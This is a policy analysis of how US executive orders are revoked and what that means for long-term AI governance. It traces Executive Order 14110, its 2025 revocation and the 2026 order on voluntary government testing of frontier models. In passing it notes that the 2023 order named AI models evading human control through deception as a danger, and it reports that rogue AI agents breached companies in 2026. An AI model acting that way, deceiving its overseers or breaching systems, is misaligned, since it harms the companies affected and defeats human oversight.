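# How Reversals of US Executive Orders Constrain Long-Term AI Governance Plans

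## How US presidents make policy and how their successors undo it

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to the executive branch, the part of the federal government that carries out the laws. Presidents use executive orders to set policy without waiting for Congress, and any later president can amend or revoke them. On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many proposals for managing the arrival of far more capable AI need a government to maintain policies, such as testing new models or holding developers to limits, for ten years or longer. Whether the US government can do that depends a good deal on which legal instrument it uses to set the policy.

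### Where an order gets its force

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but the practice is widely accepted. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces it to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a written account of their affairs.

An executive order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has. Sometimes that power comes directly from the Constitution, as when Harry Truman used his authority as commander in chief to order the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948. In domestic policy, it usually comes from a statute in which Congress delegates some authority to the president. Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat plants running during the pandemic rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate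 materials and prioritize some contracts for national defense.

Courts enforce this boundary. In 1952 Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Judges still use Justice Robert Jackson's scheme from that case, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against the will of Congress. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied Jackson's scheme against a Trump order that cut off grants to "sanctuary" cities, reasoning that Congress alone controls spending. So a president can't use an executive order to license AI developers, or to spend a billion dollars on testing their models, unless a statute already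 allows it.

Executive orders bind officials and agencies. They usually affect private people and companies only indirectly, but the effect can be strong. The government buys a great deal, and firms that want its contracts have to accept the conditions it writes into them.

An executive order seldom gives outsiders a right to sue. Modern orders commonly end with a paragraph saying they create no such right. The Supreme Court also held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that sets procedures for agencies and lets people challenge them in court, does not cover the president's own acts. People harmed by an order can still sue the officials who carry it out, arguing that the president lacked the power to issue it. But people who benefit from an order usually have no grounds to sue if officials neglect it or a new president revokes it.

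Many executive orders come out of long negotiation among agencies, according to research by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that Thrower discusses in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*. Thrower leaves open whether rescinding an order takes less of that work than writing a new one. An incoming team can start drafting before the president takes office, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that having orders ready beforehand is the only practical way for a new president to act on the first day.

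An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, a president changes or revokes it, or Congress overrides it. Congress rarely does so, because a president who supports the order can veto the bill and one who opposes it can revoke the order without legislation. Congress can also write an order into statute, as it did with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia. A president can now lift those sanctions only by the procedure in the statute.

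### The other instruments

The executive order is one instrument among several, and for a long plan the column to read is the last one.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any later president; Congress, if the order rests on power that Congress delegated; a court, if the order is unlawful |
| Presidential memorandum: a directive much like an order, with looser publication rules | The president | The same people who can end an order |
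| Agency guidance: an agency's account of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, without binding force on the public | A federal agency | The agency, usually without asking for public comment |
| Agency rule: a binding regulation under a statute | A federal agency, usually after public notice and comment | The agency, usually by the same procedure; Congress; a court |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
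| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president, though the law on withdrawing without Congress remains unsettled |
| Executive agreement: an international agreement that skips the Senate's treaty vote | The president | Usually any later president |
| State law | A state's legislature and governor, or its voters | The state; Congress, through preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law); a court |
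| Technical standard: an agreed specification for building, testing or managing a product | A standards body, with members largely from industry and government | The body; any user can also stop following it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
| Company commitment: a public promise about the company's own conduct | A company | The company, unless a law or contract holds it to the promise |

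The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, concluded in 2000 that a directive's title, such as "executive order" or "memorandum," does not change its legal effect. Choosing one over the other therefore does not make a president's policy more durable.

### A revocation, step by step

The usual textbook example of reversal concerns a workplace notice. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush issued Executive Order 12800, which required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union or stay in one. Bill Clinton took office the following January and revoked the order on 1 February. *Executive Order 12836* (Clinton, 1993) needed only two short sections. One revoked Bush's order, along with an order on construction contracts, and the other directed agency heads to promptly revoke any rules that implemented them.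 In *Statement on Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Contracting* (Clinton, 1993), issued the same day, Clinton objected that the notice left out every other right workers had under labor law, including the right to organize.

President George W. Bush brought the notice back on 17 February 2001, four weeks into his term. Executive Order 13201 (Bush, 2001) revoked the relevant part of Clinton's order and set out the poster's full wording. Contractors had to inform workers that, under federal law, nobody had to join a union to keep a job, and that workers outside the union could object to paying for anything beyond bargaining, contract administration and grievances, and might be due a refund. Contractors who did not comply could lose their contracts.

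Working regulations took effect more than three years after that signature. A training corporation linked to the United Auto Workers sued, along with others, and a district judge struck the order down in January 2002, ruling that it conflicted with federal labor law, according to the law firm KMM's *Federal Judge Invalidates Executive Order Requiring Beck Notice* (2002). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order in *UAW-Labor Employment & Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003). The final regulations took effect on 28 April 2004, according to the Department of Labor's *Regulations to Implement Executive Order 13201 Announced* (2004). They remained in force for less than five years.

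Barack Obama ended them ten days after his inauguration. His Executive Order 13496, which the Federal Register published as *Notification of Employee Rights Under Federal Labor Laws* (2009), contains the first two steps of a revocation in two consecutive sentences. One revoked Bush's order. The next instructed the heads of departments and agencies to "revoke expeditiously" everything that implemented it, so far as the law permitted. (Presidents who are less sure what they will find ask agencies to review the earlier actions first, and then to suspend, revise or rescind them.)

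The remaining steps were up to the agencies, and each required a separate action. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and take comments before making such a change, but the Labor Department rescinded its regulations on 30 March 2009 without doing so. Its Federal Register notice, *Obligation of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors; Notice of Employee Rights* (2009), explains that Bush's order had been the only authority for the regulations, so once Obama revoked it, they had no legal basis and comments would have been pointless. An agency can skip comments for this reason only when a rule rests solely on an executive order, because a rule based on a statute keeps its legal basis after the order is revoked.

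Guidance was withdrawn even faster. The office in charge of the poster took all its material on the old order off its website, as the Department of Labor's *Final Rule; Rescission of Regulations Implementing Executive Order 13201* (2009) reported on the same day.

The contract clause had to be removed separately because it was in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, which the Labor Department does not control. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA deleted the clause on 10 December 2009, more than ten months after the revocation, through the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2009-017, Revocation of Executive Order 13201* (2009). Obama's order also required a new poster about the right to organize and bargain collectively, but he postponed that requirement until regulations were ready. According to the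 Department of Labor, they took effect on 21 June 2010. For almost fifteen months, therefore, the department had no rules in effect for either the old poster or the new one.

The Congressional Research Service has used these four orders at least twice to show how impermanent executive orders are. The point holds for 1993, 2001 and 2009, when each change of party in the White House brought a reversal, but the reversals then stopped. Trump left Obama's order in place in his first term, and Richards noted in March 2021 that it was still in force. In September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, the Department of Labor was still instructing contractors to put up the Obama poster. The reason isn't obvious, but perhaps by then nobody with influence cared enough about the poster to change it. Presidents can revoke an order with a signature, but they don't always do so, and data is needed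 to show how often they do.

### Text, enforcement and effects

A revocation changes the text of a policy, but officials' enforcement of the policy and its practical effects are separate and can change at quite different speeds.

A president can end enforcement of regulations before they are repealed, as happened with Executive Order 11246. The 1965 order barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 and directed the responsible Labor Department office to immediately stop holding contractors to the affirmative action duties. The department proposed repealing the implementing regulations in July 2025 and took public comments, and its *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) set the repeal for 26 October 2026. For 21 months, the federal code therefore contained detailed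 affirmative action duties, including how to calculate hiring goals, that the office was under orders not to enforce.

The same office is also responsible for enforcing a duty that no president can revoke, because Congress wrote it into statute. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires contractors to take affirmative steps to employ people with disabilities. The lawyer Guy Brenner said in Federal News Network's *Many of the disability compliance measures federal contractors rely on are going away* (2026) that the administration had "less leeway" as a result. But the office stopped its routine audits, and *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a watchdog found it had no plans to restart them. The statute is intact, but a contractor who ignores it is now much less likely to be caught. This is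 probably the more worrying of the two cases for anyone designing a long-term AI policy, since the obvious remedy for a revocable order is to put the policy into a statute.

An executive order can also remain in force for years without achieving what the president wanted. In his first week in office, Obama issued an order that his administration presented as the first step toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open in July 2024, when the Congressional Research Service cited the order as an example of one that was not enough by itself.

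A policy's effects can outlast the policy itself. A worker who learned from a poster in 2005 that she could claim back part of her union dues still knew it after the poster came down in 2009. President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order in 1923, and in 1997, as Richards recounts, the Supreme Court held that the submerged lands inside it still belonged to the federal government and not to the state. It was doubtful whether Harding had had the authority to include those lands, but Congress had settled the matter by ratifying his order when it made Alaska a state.

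A long-term AI plan needs models to be actually tested and developers to observe limits, whether or not the order requiring this stays in force. If the plan needs ten years of steady government action, it will span at least two presidential elections. Because the Constitution allows a president only two elected terms, the president who starts the plan will almost certainly hand it to a successor, who may well belong to the other party.

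## What happened to Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI models, so his administration made policy using powers it already had and instructions to its own agencies. The order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. President Trump revoked it after 448 days. Some parts ended then, but others lasted at least another year. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought some of it back.

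### What the order required

The order's main requirements for AI developers applied to "dual-use foundation models." These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

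Companies that were developing one of these models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidance for those tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report any tests they had run on a list of dangers that included biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

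The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department could replace these placeholder thresholds. The reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used for meat plants in 2020.

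Because foreign groups can train models on rented American machines, the order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for US cloud providers. Providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities.

Most of the remaining pages addressed the government itself. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines, including a generative AI companion to its existing risk framework. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. The White House science office had to draw up a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that nobody could simply buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Other sections covered workers, civil rights, privacy and immigration.

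The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. A developer could report alarming red-team test results and still release the model.

### Revocation and review

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), which listed 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda for revocation. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Executive Order 14110 appears by number, date and title as item (ggg), between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

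The list did not include Executive Order 14141, on building AI data centers, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Trump let that order stand until July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Executive Order 14148 also directed two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate." Three days later, Trump ordered a separate review for AI in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179, Federal Register, 2025). Three senior advisers were to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder American "AI dominance." Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If they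 couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The January 23 order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, and gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which came out that July. Biden's order had already been revoked three days earlier. Some accounts date its end to January 23, possibly because the new order's opening section describes the order as revoking existing AI policies, but its working sections only set up the review.

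### What ended, what changed and what survived

The reporting duty ended immediately. The Commerce Department had been using the Defense Production Act to collect reports since early 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The bureau had taken comments but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and it never did. Unlike the rules behind the 2001 union poster, a final AI reporting rule would have rested on a statute, so the new administration would have had to repeal it, or at least decide openly to stop enforcing it.

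The cloud rules, proposed in January 2024, were also unfinished, but they had a more durable legal basis that came from presidents of both parties. Biden's clause built on Executive Order 13984, which concerned foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Trump had signed that order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and it extended a national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015. Biden kept Trump's order and added the reports on AI training. The 2025 revocation removed Biden's addition and left Trump's order in place.

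NIST's guidance needed no repeal because it was voluntary. The agency had published its companion guide on generative AI and its advice on secure software in July 2024. A guide to managing the misuse of powerful models was in its second public draft when the new president took office. Developers could keep using all three documents.

The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute, the best-known institution to come out of its work. The administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, and placed it inside NIST to take on much of the testing work. Because the order had not created the institute, revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new mission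 dropped the word "safety" and added a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology, but kept voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

The institute's agreements with companies also carried over. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and in September 2025 both described continuing joint work with the renamed center. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover all the frontier companies or provide for the public to see the results. Still, a plan that depended on government testers seeing models early would have lost less in January 2025 than the headlines suggested.

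Later changes at the center are more discouraging, and none of them required a revocation. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader, had staff reporting to the White House, and had stopped publishing its research.

OMB replaced its two memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The replacements put less emphasis on rights and more on adoption, but they keep many of the same requirements. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories of how they used AI. They also had to test risky systems before using them, assess their impact and have humans oversee them. Biden's OMB had sorted those systems into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting," and Trump's merged the two into "high-impact." One reason for the continuity is that a 2020 statute required OMB to give agencies guidance on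 AI, so it could not withdraw the old memoranda without replacing them. Another is probably that any administration wants to know what AI its own agencies are using.

Biosecurity policy fared worse. The science office had issued its DNA screening framework in April 2024, and on 5 May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The August deadline passed without a replacement. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed screening, but suppliers and laboratories were preparing for a scheme that the government had promised to change.

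The oddest survival was NSM-25, a national security memorandum that Biden's order had called for and that he signed on 24 October 2024. It covered the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and it made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact with industry for testing. Executive Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, in a single line of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By then it had been in force for 589 days, 501 of them under Trump. It is unclear how far officials followed it during that time, because agencies rarely announce that they have stopped following a document.

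Its replacement directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. But the new memorandum still requires systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," along with standard methods for testing them. It also calls for rules as consistent as possible with the OMB memorandum of April 2025, which kept much of Biden's system for governing AI.

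### Export controls under both parties

Limits on selling advanced chips abroad rest on the Export Control Reform Act, a statute Trump signed in 2018, and never depended on Executive Order 14110. Administrations of both parties have used the act. Trump's first administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology and then from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In its last week, it also issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world.

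Trump's second administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It kept the system of controls on China but repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia could sell there. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under Biden's limits. That summer it allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the considerably stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

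Export controls have persisted as a policy tool, so a plan can fairly safely assume that the US government will be able to control chip exports in 2035. It can't safely assume that a particular chip will stay out of China, because the same president reversed himself on that question within a few months.

### The partial return

In the spring of 2026, the administration turned its attention to what new models could do to computer networks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) notes that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for public release.

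White House staff drafted an order that would have asked developers for 90 days of access to new models before public release. Companies complained of overregulation, and in May Trump called off the signing, saying the order could hurt American competitiveness. A narrower version followed on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some officials had wanted mandatory terms. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and by then an outside adviser, got the access period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the licensing clause.

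Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The partners get the model early, so the general public may wait longer than 30 days.

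The order had little funding and few staff to carry it out. It relied on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new software vulnerability clearinghouse it was supposed to run. The order also expanded a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists, which Defense One reported had hired ten people in about five months.

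Under the licensing clause, nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or preclearance. The clause leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, although Defense One took it to forbid agencies from imposing licenses. The administration used one of those powers within weeks, when the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive in mid-June that forced it to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access one by one. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both episodes. It also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" and says a company has no real room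 to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

Agencies finished the framework around the deadline of 1 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that this came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. On 4 August the White House showed the framework to more than a dozen firms. It covered only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download.

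Outsiders had to guess at the rest of the administration's framework for testing AI models. More than 25 organizations from left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the lack of disclosure. The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

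### The two orders compared

The 2026 order is three pages long in the Federal Register (2026), a twelfth of its predecessor's length. The table shows the clauses on AI models and cybersecurity side by side.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Public interim threshold: 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Classified threshold based on hacking ability |
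| Who draws the line | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
| Developer's part | Compulsory, continuing reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access for the government, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who tests | The company, following NIST guidance once available | The government, through classified benchmarks |
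| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks and theft of technology |
| NIST's role | Leads on guidelines and testing methods | Takes part through consultation |
| Computing clusters and cloud customers | Reports on large clusters; planned reports on foreign customers | No equivalent |
| Government cyber defense | Pilot projects using AI to find flaws in federal systems | Orders to harden federal systems; a clearinghouse for software flaws |
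| Licensing | None created | None created, and an express disclaimer |
| Legal basis for the model clauses | Defense Production Act; emergency powers for cloud rules | No specific statute named |

The Congressional Research Service found certain tasks in the two orders similar and described a shift from AI safety to AI security. That seems right, though "security" here is narrow. The 2023 order would have covered a large enough model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, while no clause in the 2026 order would cover it.

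Trump's later order is more ambitious than Biden's in one respect. Biden's order asked companies for their test results, while Trump's seeks access to the model itself so that officials can run their own tests, which provide better evidence than a company's report. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements had already provided for such access, however.

The 2026 order is weaker on accountability. Anyone could read the 2023 threshold and estimate whether a model crossed it. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models meet a secret standard that the NSA helps to write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers check the work. There is a clear reason for secrecy, since a published hacking benchmark would help both attackers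 and developers who want to game it. But secrecy is also a problem for long-term plans, because outsiders may not find out if the next president raises the threshold until no model meets it.

### Party or events

The White House attributes the difference between the orders to the presidents who issued them. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry. If AI policy simply followed the party in power, Biden's measures would have disappeared in January 2025 and not returned until a Democrat was president again.

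The compulsory reports disappeared, as did the sections on equity and labor. But the Trump administration kept the testing center under a new name, rewrote the OMB memoranda, and left NSM-25 untouched for over a year. The revocation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Trump revoked 78 actions at once, on subjects from drug prices to the arts, and Executive Order 14110 may have been on the list mostly because Biden had signed it. In June 2026, still under a Republican president, the federal government again asked for early access to frontier models.

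The rival reading is that AI capabilities and security scares drive policy, whoever governs. Cameron saw the June order as a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach, and the title of Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) suggests a similar reading. An administration that had campaigned against AI regulation was drafting a review process within months of a model proving very good at breaking into computers. That sequence fits the rival reading, as does the long bipartisan record on chips and foreign cloud customers.

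The events of May 2026 don't fit this reading well. Mythos was just as capable on the day Trump called off the signing as on the day he signed the narrower order. The bargaining around the president had changed, and it decided how long the government would get with each model and whether companies could refuse. Three days after the June order, the same security worries also led to a memorandum telling the military to adopt AI faster. Fear of a model can lead a government to slow down or to race, and fear alone doesn't determine which it does.

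Both readings are probably partly right. Events seem to determine whether the government wants to examine frontier models at all, while the party and faction in power determine whether companies have to cooperate, which dangers count and who examines the models. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence because it rests on one change of party and one president's change of mind. A better test will come in January 2029, when a new president has to decide what to do with Executive Order 14409.

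Neither reading is very encouraging for someone planning ten years of steady oversight. For 498 days between the revocation and the June 2026 order, no executive order called for developers to show the government new models. That is longer than Executive Order 14110 had been in force. Voluntary agreements covered part of the gap for the companies that had signed them.

Policy can also change faster when it follows events rather than elections. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, the same day that technology companies signed a separate accord. Five days later, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, described a new body under the director of national intelligence, with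 the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Only two months earlier, 高 had reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of AI oversight. Even before that, five Democratic senators had complained in a letter to the White House that companies needed clear rules instead of shifting, temporary directives.

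## How often executive orders are revoked, and why some last

Presidents leave most of the executive orders they inherit in place. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) tracked nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that about 75 percent had never been formally revoked. Thrower's *Between Two Fires* found more turnover among orders from 1949 to 2013. Presidents revoked 31 percent of them, amended 21 percent and "superseded" 9 percent, a label they use loosely for anything from a small correction to a complete replacement. They altered 50 percent in total, since some orders were changed in more than one of these ways.

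The average in either study is probably too reassuring a guide to the order behind a ten-year AI plan, because it includes thousands of orders on land, pay and office routine that no later president had a reason to oppose.

### What makes revocation more likely

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates how different conditions change the chance that an order still in force will end in a given year. The conditions can be fixed at signing, such as whether the order rests on a statute, or change over time, such as who is president.

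Presidents were more likely to revoke orders issued by presidents further from them ideologically. Orders from periods of divided government, when the president and Congress belong to different parties, tended to last longer. So did orders that rested on statutory authority and orders on foreign policy. Thrower argues that these orders last because they are less controversial. A president who faces a hostile Congress has to settle for a more moderate order, so a successor gains less by revoking it.

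The exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight. In the supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky reran the analysis after correcting the data, which had missed 20 revocations and credited 65 to the wrong president. The results changed little when they used Thrower's full set of control variables. But the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which controls they included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust. Long-term planners can also do the least about such disagreement, because nobody knows in advance who the later presidents will be.

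Thrower's later study looked more closely at the president deciding whether to revoke. Its statistical model covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013, of which presidents revoked 972. An order's average risk of revocation in any one year was 1.1 percent. The odds of revocation fell by 86 percent when the other party controlled Congress, which would lower the average risk to about 0.2 percent. The odds fell by 83 percent when the president's disapproval rating rose from 28 to 46 percent, and by 56 percent in a presidential election year. *Between Two Fires* attributes these declines to the visibility of revocation, which allows Congress and the public to punish presidents for it.

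Presidents in that position may amend the order instead. When Congress was more united, and so better able to pass a law in response, the odds of revocation fell but the odds of amendment rose by 90 percent. Orders based on a recent statute were also less likely to be revoked and more likely to be amended. A statutory basis therefore seems to protect an order's existence better than its content. If an order requires companies to test AI models above some threshold, changing the threshold could do as much damage as revoking the order.

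Because of the trouble with the controls, Lowande and Poznansky took a simpler approach in their own analysis and measured whether an order was revoked during the next full presidential term. The average risk was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government.

Party matters, but less than news coverage of a new president's first week suggests. Presidents mostly revoked orders signed by presidents of their own party, and in 29 percent of cases they revoked an order they had signed themselves.

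### Results that a successor can't undo

A policy's results can remain after a president revokes it. Lowande and Poznansky use the term "outcome immutability" for how hard those results are to undo. For example, Joe Biden paused construction of Donald Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of barrier are still standing.

To measure immutability across thousands of orders, the researchers looked at what each order did with things the government owns or people it employs. They counted an order as immutable if it released something the government couldn't recover, such as land or classified information. Orders that moved or altered property also qualified, as did those that assigned property or staff to a specific purpose. An order that only set up an advisory commission or called for new regulations didn't qualify, even if it might eventually lead to something irreversible. The researchers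 classified 63 percent of the orders by searching for words in their titles. They coded the rest by hand without seeing the date or the president's name, and in a test sample two coders agreed 89 percent of the time.

About 41 percent of orders qualified. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of those and 30 percent of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap was 6.6 points in the model of the next presidential term, which accounts for political conditions.

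Their example of this mechanism is military surplus. Since 1997 the Defense Department has passed equipment worth more than $7.4 billion to local police forces. After photographs from Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014 showed police with military gear, Barack Obama signed an order that recalled tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing, and banned the transfer of .50 caliber weapons. Police forces gave up the recalled items within six months. The army had no use for most of them and storage was expensive, so the department generally had them cut up for scrap. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armored vehicles during target practice.

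Trump revoked the order in 2017, which restored the permission but could not bring back the vehicles. Very little happened afterward. No .50 caliber weapons went to police, and the value of controlled equipment in police hands fell slightly, from $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's term to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018.

The case is persuasive about the vehicles but less so about the weapons. Nobody had destroyed the .50 caliber guns in a recall, so perhaps police forces didn't want them. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose cases where they expected to find the mechanism.

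The coding also classifies some easily reversed orders as immutable. Its word list covers orders that impose sanctions or block property, but a president can lift sanctions by signing a new order. Trump did so in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's sanctions order on the West Bank. Some of the 9-point gap may also reflect orders that had already been carried out. If an order transferred a piece of land in 1940, a later president gains nothing by revoking it.

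Immutable orders made up most executive orders until the early 1950s, but only about one in five since Ronald Reagan took office. One likely reason for the decline is that the government has fewer assets left to dispose of. The researchers also found no immutable orders on education or social welfare, where presidents have almost no property to hand out.

Orders can also last because they create supporters, an effect known as policy feedback. *Persistent unilateral action* models how an order can strengthen a weak interest group enough to soften later opposition.

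### Why the average misleads

Many of the orders that presidents revoked were already defunct. In 1986 Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders that the White House described as "obsolete or inactive." These make up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Revoking them changed almost no policy, but it set a record and gave the administration some press coverage for its campaign against red tape. Lowande and Poznansky point out that Thrower's main effects become weaker when these revocations are excluded.

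Excluding the obsolete orders that Reagan cleared out would make executive orders look even more durable. But many unrevoked orders are also obsolete, and remain in force on paper only because no one has bothered to remove them. A planner can learn very little from their survival about how long a policy will last when one party wants it and the other dislikes it.

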